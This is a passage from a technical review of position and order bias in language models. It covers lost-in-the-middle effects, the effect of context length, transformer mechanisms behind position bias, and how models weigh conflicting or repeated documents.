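In the realistic test, Cuconasu and colleagues arranged the top five search results in the search engine's order, its reverse, a random order, and two orders designed to exploit the position preferences they had just measured. Llama 3.3 70B scored between 74.3% and 75.5% across these arrangements, and Qwen 2.5 7B between 68.5% and 71.7%. No arrangement differed significantly from random order for any of the models. This is probably because good search engines also rank misleading passages highly, so moving the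 top results to favoured positions promotes misleading passages along with useful ones. With the stronger search methods, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten results.

This is good evidence that reordering search results won't improve average accuracy much on short factual questions. Order may still affect individual answers, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average. The prompts were also short by current standards, with five or ten passages.

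Newer tests with longer prompts suggest that whether models overlook the middle depends heavily on the surrounding text. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved a whole school maths problem, including its question, from the end of a prompt to the middle. They tested nine models on prompts of 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The surrounding text was either other maths problems with worked solutions, similar problems without solutions, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news.

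When the filler was worked solutions, the accuracy of Xiaomi's older MiMo-v2-Flash fell from 96% at the end of a 64,000-token prompt to 8% in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, lost 32 points. The other three recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, stayed within 4 points of their accuracy at the end. When the filler was unanswered problems, all four recent models lost between 16 and 56 points in the middle, depending on the model and the length of the prompt. Unrelated prose lowered accuracy only slightly for most of the older models, even at 64,000 tokens.

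The losses among unanswered problems may not come from position alone. A model given hundreds of open questions could easily answer the wrong one, and the last question in a prompt is usually the one the user wants answered. In the five older models, 76% of wrong answers in the middle matched the correct answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% at the end. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end of an 8,000-token prompt brought every model back to within 4 points of its accuracy at the end position, but the copy also makes it clearer which problem to solve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from similar questions could explain the result. They also used only 50 problems per condition, so the margin of error is about 14 points either way when accuracy is near 50%, which is too wide to settle the small differences but not the largest ones.

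### Length as a separate cause

Even a model with no position bias might do worse on a longer input. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by putting filler between the facts a model needed and the question. The tasks included school maths, exam questions, programming, and adding up three numbers from a list of fifty. In a separate test, they asked models to recite the facts and the question word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, as many as it did without filler, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%.

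A model that can recite a passage on request may not have used it when solving the problem. Du and colleagues therefore masked the filler so that the model could process only the facts and the question. This removed the distracting text but kept the facts far from the question. With 30,000 masked tokens between them, Llama's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 66.5% in maths and from 62.8% to 41.7% on exam questions.

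Another test removed the distance between the facts and the question by placing them side by side, after up to 30,000 tokens of blank space. Accuracy still fell by as much as 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral 7B. Neither test removes both distraction and distance, since a model can still process blank space. But accuracy fell in both tests, so neither distraction nor distance can be the whole explanation.

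These findings are compatible with those of Veseli and colleagues, since missed passages could explain most of the difference between positions, while length lowers accuracy at every position. But the size of the length effect varies. With 30,000 tokens of blank space between the facts and the question, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points in maths and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2, and both still added the numbers without error. Both models are now well behind the best current models.

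Frontier models accept much longer inputs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* documentation page lists a context window of a million tokens for that model. Agentpedia, a website about AI models, reproduces GraphWalks test scores from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, a restricted-release model with the same capabilities as Fable 5. GraphWalks fills the prompt with a list of links between points in a large network. In one version, the model must follow links outwards from a starting point and list the points it reaches. The score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the model omits points or lists wrong ones. Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1.

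In another version, the model only has to find the points that link directly to a given one, and Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on this at a million tokens. So it could find scattered entries almost perfectly in a very long text, but did less well when it had to chain them together. The decline on the harder version may not be due to length alone, because a longer prompt also contains a larger network.

Scores like these are averages over whole prompts, so they do not show whether position matters. Developers' own results rarely show it either. Zhang and colleagues found no scores from any of seven well-known families of long-context tests in the main results tables for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, which emphasised programming and agent tasks instead. They also examined eleven long-context benchmarks and found none that controlled position, filler and length together in reasoning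 tasks.

### Finding one passage and weighing many

Most of these tests have one relevant passage, and the model should ignore everything else. But a summary of a public consultation has to draw on many passages that disagree with each other.

*Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) tested models on questions whose answers require information from several documents. It found that accuracy depended on where those documents were in the prompt and where they were relative to each other. This is a step towards testing how models weigh competing arguments, but the documents complement one another, so the model has to combine them without deciding how much each should count.

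Cuconasu and colleagues tested something closer to competing arguments by putting a correct passage and a hard distractor in the same prompt. Across the three positions of the correct passage that allow a direct comparison, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy averaged 79.9% without the hard distractor, 73.8% with it in third place and 72.5% with it in last place, where it was most misleading. Adding the distractor therefore lowered accuracy by about six points, and moving it from third to last place lowered it by only about one more. However, this test has a correct answer, so the model should ideally give the distractor no weight, whereas two sincere arguments on opposite sides of a policy both deserve some weight, and there is no answer key for how much.

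A model can pass every retrieval test and still weigh competing arguments unevenly. Suppose it reads ten equally strong responses to a consultation, five in favour of a proposal followed by five against. It can quote any of them accurately, but it counts the last three twice when it summarises the overall view. The five responses in favour count as 5 and the five against as 8, so support comes out at 38%. With the two groups in reverse order, support comes out at 62%. A retrieval test would show perfect accuracy at every position, so a researcher would have to reorder the whole set and compare the summaries to detect the bias.

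## Why does position matter inside a language model?

Most chatbots run on a transformer, a type of neural network whose design treats early and late tokens differently even before any training. Training sometimes strengthens this bias and sometimes almost removes it. Researchers can now explain much of how a token's position affects its influence on the output, but much less of what happens when a model weighs arguments.

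### How a transformer reads a prompt

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called its representation, and passes the representations through a stack of layers that update them. It chooses the next token using only the last position's representation after the final layer. Information from earlier in the prompt can therefore affect this choice only if the layers carry it to the last position. Four parts of the design influence which information gets there.

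Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention layer scores every token in view by how well the two match. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token receives a weighted average of information from those tokens. In "The judge fined the company because it lied", most of the weight for "it" might go to "company".

The causal mask limits each token to information from itself and earlier tokens, so a token can influence those after it but not those before it. Developers train these models to predict the next token at every point in a text, and without the mask a model could look ahead at the answer.

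The residual connection adds attention's output to a token's existing representation instead of replacing it, so some of the original information remains through every layer.

Positional encoding gives the model information about order. One method, ALiBi, lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them. Another, rotary encoding (RoPE), rotates the vectors used to compute each score by an angle that depends on each token's position, so that the score depends on distance. Both methods tend to favour nearby tokens. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) distinguishes positional encoding, which is how a model represents order, from position bias, which is how its architecture processes order and can exist without positional encoding.

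### A three-token example

Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each position attends equally to its own token and all earlier ones. The model has no positional encoding and, for now, no residual connection. After one layer, position one contains only token one. Position two contains half of token one and half of token two, and position three contains a third of each token.

In the second layer, the last position takes a third of each of these mixtures:

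Token one: 1/3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 0.61

Token two: 1/3 × (0 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 0.28

Token three: 1/3 × (0 + 0 + 1/3) = 0.11

The result is primacy, because token one is in all three mixtures and token three is in only one.

Now add a residual connection, so that each layer keeps half of a token's own value and takes the other half from attention. After two layers, the shares are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. This is a U-shape, and it needed no training. But it depends on the number of layers and on how much each layer keeps:

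| Set-up | Token one | Token two | Token three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, attention only | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 2 layers, keeping 50% | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 12 layers, keeping 50% | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 12 layers, keeping 90% | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

(The last row adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

The high value at the end belongs only to the last token, which keeps part of itself at every layer. Among the tokens before it, influence still falls from first to last, as it would in a longer prompt. When a model compares two arguments, the last token is usually part of the question or a formatting marker, so this mechanism alone does not favour the second argument.

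### Why the first token gains influence with depth

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of the attention-only case, in which the weights can be unequal. Softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero, so every layer passes on some information from the first token. If the numbers that determine the attention scores stay within fixed limits, the first token's share approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. Limiting attention to a window of recent tokens slows this but does not prevent it.

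Positional encoding, by contrast, favours recent tokens. Wu and colleagues showed that in a model with t layers and an ALiBi-style distance penalty of strength m, influence peaks about t/(eᵐ − 1) tokens before the last position. With m = 0.1, the peak is about 95 tokens back after ten layers and 190 after twenty. The peak moves towards recent tokens as the penalty gets stronger and towards earlier ones as layers are added.

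They also trained small attention-only networks to match an item to one of eight labelled items. To test for bias, they put the same item in two positions and counted only one position's label as correct. When the right item had been equally likely to appear anywhere during training, the networks favoured early positions, and adding layers strengthened this bias. A U-shape appeared only in networks with positional encoding, and only when the right item had always been first or last in training.

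Even very deep real models give later tokens considerable influence, contrary to what the attention-only theorem predicts. Wu and colleagues listed this mismatch as an open problem, and Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) addressed it in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* by including the residual connection. They proved that, under mild conditions, the causal mask shifts influence towards early tokens, while a stronger residual connection and an encoding that favours nearby tokens shift it towards late ones. With infinitely many layers, later tokens keep some influence if the total weight that the layers give to attention is finite. Otherwise, all influence ends up with the first token.

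Herasimchyk and colleagues tested this on ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured a token's influence by how much a tiny change in its representation changes the probability of the predicted next token. They defined a prediction's error as the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, that influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one. The attention-only theory had an error of 0.62, and a rule that keeps half at every layer, as in the example, had an error of 0.60. When they estimated from each model how much every layer kept, the error fell to 0.09.

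This is good evidence that the three forces account for most of the average influence profile in these models. But because the researchers took the mixing weights from trained models, the fit doesn't show how much of the profile existed before training. They also left open whether the profile explains how well models do on tasks.

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) seems to contradict the claim that depth favours early tokens. The study measured how much each position contributed to the next-word prediction at every layer of four trained models. Recency bias grew steadily with depth, while primacy bias peaked in early layers and then declined. Scrambling the words hardly changed these patterns.

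The two findings, however, come from measuring different things. Rahimi and colleagues tracked which positions matter at each layer, not where the information in them came from. By the last layer, everything that affects the prediction has to be in the last position, including information from the first token. Their measure of recency would therefore increase with depth even in a model that relied mostly on the beginning of the text.

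### A bias before training

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, examined models before any training. With random weights, the attention scores carry almost no information, so each token gives nearly equal weight to everything in view, as in the three-token example. Without residual connections, the influence of a token at a fraction x of the way through a long text is then proportional to

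(ln 1/x)ᴴ⁻¹

where H is the number of layers. With two layers, a token 1% of the way through has 6.6 times the influence of one at the halfway point. With five layers, it has about 1,900 times as much. Residual connections add a spike at the last token.

An untrained 24-layer version of Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, had the predicted U-shape over 2,048 tokens. Removing its rotary position encoding made almost no difference, so the encoding was not the cause. Untrained GPT-2 models showed the same pattern.

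Chowdhury then compared the untrained Qwen2 with the fully trained version. In this model, training deepened the dip, raising the ratio between the highest and lowest influence from about 100 to about 1,000. It also spread the spike at the last token over the final 10–15% of the text, so the bias toward the last token became closer to a bias toward the last passage.

### Attention sinks

Softmax attention weights must add up to 1 even when no available token is relevant. In most transformers, much of the spare weight goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters, where the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer. Adding a gate that can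 reduce attention's output to nearly zero cut the average to 4.8%.

The first token is a convenient place for this weight because every later token can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the causal mask as a network of one-way links through which information from the first token can reach every other token. Softmax may not be the whole explanation, though. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) found a similar concentration on the first token in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model without softmax attention, and this concentration grew with depth.

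Researchers also disagree about what a sink does, according to the literature review in *BOS Summary* (2026). Some see it as a way for the model to do nothing, which limits how much information the layers mix. Others argue that it stores information about the input as a whole, which affects the output.

An attention sink at the first token does not imply a preference for the first argument, because that token is often a marker with no content of its own. A model can give it almost half of its attention without favouring the text that follows. *Found in the Middle* (2024) is more relevant to arguments because it measured attention to whole documents. In Vicuna-7B, attention was highest for the first and last documents whatever their content, and the model's answers drew heavily on the first document. This correlation does not show that the attention caused the answers to draw on that document.

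Rizwan and colleagues report that sinks and position bias varied independently in their models, which had only about a million parameters. The evidence for this is weak, because their estimates of position bias varied widely between training runs and two of their four designs never learned the task. Their result on where sinks come from is clearer. Networks trained to predict every token in a sequence gave the first token 31.6% of their attention, compared with 4.9% for identical networks trained to predict only the final answer. Both groups found the answer about equally often, so the sink did not help with retrieval in this task.

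### What training requires a model to remember

In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) proposed that position bias is partly an adaptation to training. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. In one task, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order, so every item mattered equally. In another, it had to repeat only the last few items, up to seven.

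Models trained on the whole list recalled nearly all of it but tended to start from the beginning. Models trained on the last few items recalled later items better. When the researchers combined the tasks, both GPT-2 models recalled the ends of the list better than the middle. The Llama model still recalled almost everything but now began its answers from either end.

A task that requires every item equally does not obviously favour the beginning of the list, so Salvatore and colleagues repeated the whole-list task with two other model designs. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time, showed primacy, but T5, which has a component that reads the input in both directions, did not. This supports the view that primacy arises when a model reads in one direction and has to remember the whole list, although they tested only one network of each kind.

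They also disabled attention layers with strong sinks. In the whole-list task, this harmed recall of the first item most, and in the combined task it removed GPT-2's U-shape. Recall of the last few items in the other task hardly changed. Recall also fell across the rest of the list, so the intervention did more than remove primacy. But disrupting attention to other positions caused only local losses, which suggests the sink had a special role.

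The experiment shows that retrieval demands can produce the curve in small models. It doesn't show how much of a chatbot's bias comes from those demands, because word lists are much simpler than ordinary training text.

### Models that read in both directions

Masked diffusion language models have no causal mask, so each token can draw on text before and after it. They start with blanks in place of the response and fill them in over several steps. If the causal mask produces primacy, these models should show less of it.

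Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025), in *Masks Can Be Distracting*, tested two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, on simple word puzzles. The prompt contained ten examples of the rule the model needed and forty irrelevant ones. Accuracy was highest when the ten useful examples came right before the question and fell steadily as they moved further away, with no strong advantage for examples at the start of the prompt. The researchers then moved the question to different places in the prompt, and the models still did best when the useful examples were near it. The models therefore favored text near the answer, rather than text late in the prompt.

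Piskorz and colleagues suspect that this preference comes from training, which gives extra weight to cases with only a few blanks, where nearby words are usually enough to fill them. *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) similarly found that text far from a blank contributes little to learning. Diffusion models also have attention sinks, but *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that these move between steps and are not confined to the beginning of the text.

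The preference disappeared in shorter prompts on an easier retrieval task. In *Prefilling-dLLM*, Xiong, Han and colleagues (2026) moved the relevant document among ten positions and found that Dream-7B answered every question correctly in prompts of up to 4,000 tokens, twice its training length. In prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, it did better when the relevant document was near the response. They asked only 30 questions per position, which is enough to detect a large bias but not a small one.

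One of Piskorz and colleagues' results does not fit the causal-mask explanation. The diffusion models they tested have no causal mask, but still showed a U-shape in how strongly each example influenced the output. The models' accuracy was not U-shaped, which limits what the influence measurements of Herasimchyk and colleagues and of Chowdhury can show about performance.

### Is the bias inevitable?

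Chowdhury calls the middle deficit a "structural inevitability" of deep transformers, but says the paper does not claim the bias is insurmountable. The mathematics supports a narrower claim that a network with a causal mask and residual connections starts out with a U-shaped bias when its attention is close to uniform. Once training makes attention depend on content, the formula no longer applies.

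In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) examined the general case mathematically. They found that the mask can amplify the influence of early tokens and that residual connections can preserve a bias towards late ones, but neither alone forces a U-shape. They also derived conditions for a U-shape to appear, which depend on the model's weights and the data.

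Training can reduce the deficit. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B as it trained on more long texts. At first, the model had particular trouble predicting the right answer when the relevant passage was 30–80% of the way through prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. Further training substantially reduced the problem. The Llama model that recalled nearly every noun also had a causal mask and residual connections, and some large recent models show only small differences between positions.

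The main opposing evidence is Chowdhury's trained Qwen2, but it is one small model, and the measurement is an average over many texts. A model could give the middle of a text little influence on average and still use a passage there when a question requires it. The trained Qwen2 did respond to content in one way, with sharp peaks in its influence profile where one document ended and another began.

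### What this leaves unexplained about weighing arguments

These accounts describe how strongly a token influences the output, or whether a model can retrieve it, but not how much an argument persuades the model. A model might draw heavily on an argument to reject it, and the influence measurements record the size of a response but not its direction. Wu and colleagues' test, which put the same item in two places, comes closest to a conflict between equal claims, but it used tiny networks and meaningless labels.

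The accounts also don't predict which side will benefit from the order. A strong recency effect could explain why Mistral Small favoured the party shown second in the legal trials. But a fixed preference for one position can't explain GPT-5-nano's flips, which went almost equally in both directions. Any of those flips caused by order rather than random variation between runs must also have depended on the arguments themselves.

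The causal mask could produce order effects. It lets the first of two arguments influence how a model represents the second, but not the reverse. Asch suggested that people similarly interpret later adjectives in light of earlier ones. If this happens in models, reversing the order could change how the model interprets each argument, which could help either side.

One could test this by blocking attention from the second argument to the first, while letting the question and the answer attend to both. If verdicts then depended less on order, the first argument had probably been changing how the model read the second. Any remaining order effect would have to come from position itself.

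## When documents conflict, does the first one win?

When two documents in a prompt disagree, the first one often has an advantage, but order usually affects the answer much less than the documents' content does. The advantage is weak or absent in some recent models, and in some tasks the last document has the advantage instead.

### One document on each side

Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, gave six open models 920 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether exercise can lower cholesterol. Each question came with two web pages, one supporting the accepted answer and one contradicting it. The researchers took each answer from the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next token, with reasoning modes off. This involves no random sampling, so noise between runs can't explain the differences between prompts. Average accuracy depended on what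 the prompt contained:

| Documents in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Correct page only | 91.6% |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% |

Replacing the correct page with the incorrect one lowered the models' scores by 49 points, and reversing the order of the two pages lowered them by 11. The models did about as well as they had with no documents when the correct page came first, and worse than that when the incorrect page came first.

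The average hides large differences between models. Each page supports one of only two possible answers, so a model that is right when the correct page comes first and wrong when it comes second has followed the first page both times. The accuracy gap and the flip rate together give the share of questions on which this happened:

first page wins both times = (flip rate + accuracy gap) / 2

last page wins both times = (flip rate − accuracy gap) / 2

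| Model | Accuracy, correct page first | Accuracy, correct page second | Flip rate | First page wins both times | Last page wins both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 61.5% | 25.1% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Meditron3-8B | 78.5% | 71.3% | 16.5% | 11.8% | 4.7% |
| Phi-4 | 84.7% | 65.3% | 25.2% | 22.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 72.9% | 16.7% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.1% | 75.9% | 16.5% | 15.9% | 0.7% |
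| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 11.4% | 6.7% | 4.7% |

Phi-4, a Microsoft model and the largest of the six at 14 billion parameters, had the widest gap, 19.3 points. Qwen3-8B changed fewer answers, but the changes almost always favoured the first page, by 146 questions to 6. Llama-3.1-8B changed as many answers as Phi-4 but was much less consistent about which page it followed.

Qwen3.5-9B, the newest model, had a gap of only 2.1 points, which could be due to chance. It still changed its answer on 105 of the 920 questions, or about one in nine.

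Two features of the experiment make the advantage harder to interpret. The prompt gave the question first, then the two pages, then a cue to answer, so the first page was also the one closest to the question. Han and colleagues did not try putting the question elsewhere. Some of the conflicts were also less clear-cut than the labels suggest. In the cholesterol example, the "correct" page said that the right workouts raise protective HDL cholesterol and lower triglycerides, while the "incorrect" one said that exercise does not directly lower cholesterol, and a careful reader could accept both.

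### Confidence under conflicting evidence

A model can remain confident in an answer that depends on the order of the pages. In the cholesterol example, Qwen3-8B answered yes when the correct page came first and no when it came second, and gave each answer a probability that rounds to 100%. Han and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, but a similar problem appears in the averages, where putting the incorrect page first lowered accuracy by 11.1 points and confidence by only 1.1.

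They measured the mismatch with expected calibration error. This sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages those differences. If a model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence, that group has an error of 25 points. The average error was 5.7 points with only the correct page and 45.6 with only the incorrect one. With both pages, the error was 8.4 points when the correct page came first and 16.8 when it came second.

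Conflicting documents do not always make a model less confident, and perhaps they shouldn't. When Han and colleagues added the correct page before the incorrect one, four of the six models became more certain on average. Suppose a model is initially 90% sure of the right answer, and the incorrect page lowers this to 40%, so that it gives the wrong answer with 60% confidence. If adding the correct page brings it back to 90% on the right answer, its confidence has risen from 60% to 90% because the two pages cancelled out, which is reasonable. The model makes an error if its confidence depends on the order of the pages.

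Han and colleagues also tried to identify the answers that a system should withhold. They trained a simple classifier to estimate the risk that an answer was confidently wrong, meaning wrong with more than 70% confidence. The classifier used the model's confidence and numerical summaries of the question and pages. They then ranked the answers by a combined score:

score = ½ × confidence − ½ × estimated risk

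The system answers only the questions with the highest scores. When the incorrect page came first, ranking questions by these scores instead of by confidence alone improved accuracy on the answered questions by 3.6 points when the system aimed to answer 75% of all questions, 10.4 points at 50% and 14.4 points at 25%. When the prompt contained only the incorrect page, the gains were 7.2, 20.4 and 33.4 points.

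These gains probably overstate what a real system could achieve. Han and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each condition, on questions whose answers they knew. In a real search, no label shows whether the misleading page comes first. They also tried training the classifier without labelled errors, by having it predict when the model's confidence would fall far below its level with only the correct page in the prompt. This version separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's confidence did. The test sets were also small, at 184 questions (a fifth of 920), so the results at the 25% level rest on about 46 answers per model.

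### Several documents on each side

A search on a contested question usually returns more than two documents, so their number could matter as well as their order. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) studies this with GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. It includes 15,058 web passages, about nine per question. Two language models labelled which side each passage took, and Naphade checked 100 labels by hand and agreed with 99. About three-quarters of the passages were labelled "weak", meaning they had no citations, data or expert testimony.

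Naphade asked four models each question first without documents and then with all the documents. Adding the documents changed 10.4% to 21.5% of answers, depending on the model. (This differs from the flip rate used elsewhere in this report, which compares one document order with another.) The models' final answers agreed with the side that had more documents 68% to 73% of the time. The number of documents may not be the reason, since a model trained on the web may already favor the answer that most web pages support.

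To measure how far documents move a model, Naphade defined "plasticity" as the average change in the probability of "yes", ignoring its direction:

plasticity = average of |probability of yes with documents − probability of yes without|

Plasticity averages the size of the changes, ignoring their direction. If one answer moves up by 30 points and another down by 30, the average change is zero, but the plasticity is 30 points. The paper reports a plasticity of 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B and about ten times that for the smaller DeepSeek-R1-8B, and concludes that larger models' prior beliefs are harder to shift.

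The figure for Llama is almost certainly wrong. It matches the net change in the model's average probability of "yes", from 0.681 to 0.688, in which movements in opposite directions cancel. It is also hard to reconcile with the 12.1% of answers that the documents changed. Naphade also fitted a curve to ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters:

plasticity = 0.180 × (billions of parameters)^−0.097

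For a model with 70 billion parameters, this gives 0.119, sixteen times the reported figure. The curve implies that plasticity falls by about a third between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. That trend is much weaker than the headline comparison suggests, and it comes from only 100 questions.

To test position, Naphade gave the models one document on each side and compared how often they kept their original answer when the supporting document came first and when it came last. All four models kept their answer more often when the supporting document came first, by 3.5 points for Llama-3.1-70B. This is the same quantity as the accuracy gap in the health questions, since both equal the share of cases in which the first document wins in both orders minus the share in which the last one does. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 9.0 points on the health questions. Size may explain some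 of the difference, but the questions and documents also differed. Naphade's prompt also put the question before the documents.

When Naphade asked, the models detected a contradiction almost 90% of the time and matched documents to the correct sides about 76% of the time. This suggests that their errors often came from how they weighed the documents, though the mismatches show that they did not fully understand them either.

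### Repetition

A paraphrase of a document that the model has already read adds no evidence. Three independent documents that each double the odds on a claim would together raise them from even to 8:1. One document and two paraphrases of it should raise them only to 2:1, because the paraphrases would repeat its content whether or not the claim was true. A model that treated the paraphrases as independent would still reach 8:1.

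Naphade compared the two cases on 200 questions. In one condition, the model received more and more distinct documents opposing its original answer. In the other, it received more and more paraphrases of a single opposing document, which GPT-4o had written. All the documents in a prompt took the same side, so position could not favour either side.

| Model | Answers changed by distinct documents | Answers changed by paraphrases | Average number needed, distinct | Average number needed, paraphrases |
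|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers than distinct documents did in every model, by 6 to 12 points, but they needed more documents on average to do it. Both can be true because the average covers only the answers that changed, and those that changed late raise it. In Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents changed more answers when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew.

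When Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer, a single opposing document was usually enough. The average was 1.27 documents, and since every change requires at least one, at most 27% of the changes required more than one.

Two other differences between the conditions could have helped the paraphrases. GroupQA averages only four or five documents on each side of a question, while GPT-4o can write any number of paraphrases. If the distinct documents ran out first, the paraphrases had more chances to change the answer. GPT-4o may also have turned clumsy web text into clearer prose. A fairer test would use equal numbers of documents and have GPT-4o rewrite the distinct ones too.

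The advantage of repetition shrank when the prompt began with one document on each side. The models then changed their answers less often and needed more documents to do so. In Llama-3.1-70B, extra paraphrases lost their influence faster than extra distinct documents. But some of the smaller models still responded more to paraphrases in certain conditions.

Naphade compares the result to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Griffin and colleagues that tested a language model for this effect. The model rated repeated statements as truer, but not as significantly more interesting or important, so it was not simply rating familiar statements higher on every scale. According to the paper, it is unclear whether the result holds for newer models or other kinds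 of prompt.

### Can the model say which document moved it?

If models could report which documents influenced them, users could spot an answer that rested on a repeated or badly placed source. Naphade tested this on 200 questions by asking Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its answer most. He then removed each document in turn and measured the change in the probability of "yes". On 26% of questions, the model had named the document with the largest effect. With nine documents, guessing would be right about 11% of the time, so the model's reports were better than chance but usually wrong.

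The removal test isn't a perfect standard either. When two documents make the same point, removing either one may change nothing because the other remains, so the test could fail to detect a large combined influence. When all the effects are small, which document has the largest one is close to arbitrary, so some of the model's 74% of misses may be near-ties rather than false reports.

Asking the models to reason step by step did not help much. In Naphade's test, it changed the average probability of "yes" by less than a percentage point. He concludes that the reasoning mostly justified answers the models had already formed. But his prompt asked for reasoning only after the model had given a first answer, and that answer might have anchored it. Changes in opposite directions could also have cancelled out in the average.

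### One strong result among neutral ones

Both experiments used yes-or-no answers and small or older models. Igoe and colleagues tested two more capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, although newer versions have replaced both. In their position test, described earlier, they put one strong result in each of four positions in a list of neutral ones and measured the models' beliefs in decibans.

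Three decibans roughly double the odds, and one raises them by 26%, wherever the belief starts. The table shows how much further each model's belief moved when the strong result came first than when it came later:

| Model | Advantage of first place (decibans) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 |
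| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 |

Ibis0 is a set of three models that Igoe and colleagues made by training Qwen3 to give accurate probabilities. The classifier version outputs a single number instead of text.

Four of the seven models gave the first place extra weight. Claude Opus 5 and the reasoning version of Ibis0 slightly favoured later places, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear preference. Igoe and colleagues compared the first place with the average of the other three because comparing only the first and last places can hide a bias. In Ibis0 without reasoning, for example, the strong result had as much extra influence in last place as in first, so that comparison would have shown almost no difference.

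Reasoning reduced the advantage of coming first by about half a deciban in both Qwen3 and Ibis0. The estimate for Ibis0 is precise, but the one for Qwen3 only just excludes zero. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that reasoning models were generally less sensitive than other models to the order of correct and conflicting evidence, with OpenAI's o3-mini the most stable.

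The Ibis0 classifier made the best forecasts of the seven models but had the largest position bias. Its bias of a single deciban is not trivial compared with the effect of evidence in a related test, where sixteen results together moved its belief an average of 3.65 decibans towards the truth.

Igoe and colleagues also checked whether models changed their stated odds by the right amount after each new result. They compared each change with the change in how often such hypotheses proved true. Every model overreacted, though the best Ibis0 model's changes were close to the right size. Those of Qwen3 without reasoning were about eight times too large. Random variation in the stated probabilities makes the overreaction look somewhat larger than it is. A model that overreacts to each result will overstate the case when many results point the same way, whatever their order.

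### Comparing the sizes

Comparing these results requires converting shifts in belief into changed answers. A shift of 1.01 decibans, the largest that Igoe and colleagues found, turns a "no" into a "yes" only if the model's probability was between about 44% and 50%. If the model's probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the shift would change about 6% of answers. Claude Opus 5's shift of 0.27 decibans would change fewer than 2%. These figures are close to the 3.5 points for Llama-3.1-70B and well below the 19.3 points for Phi-4.

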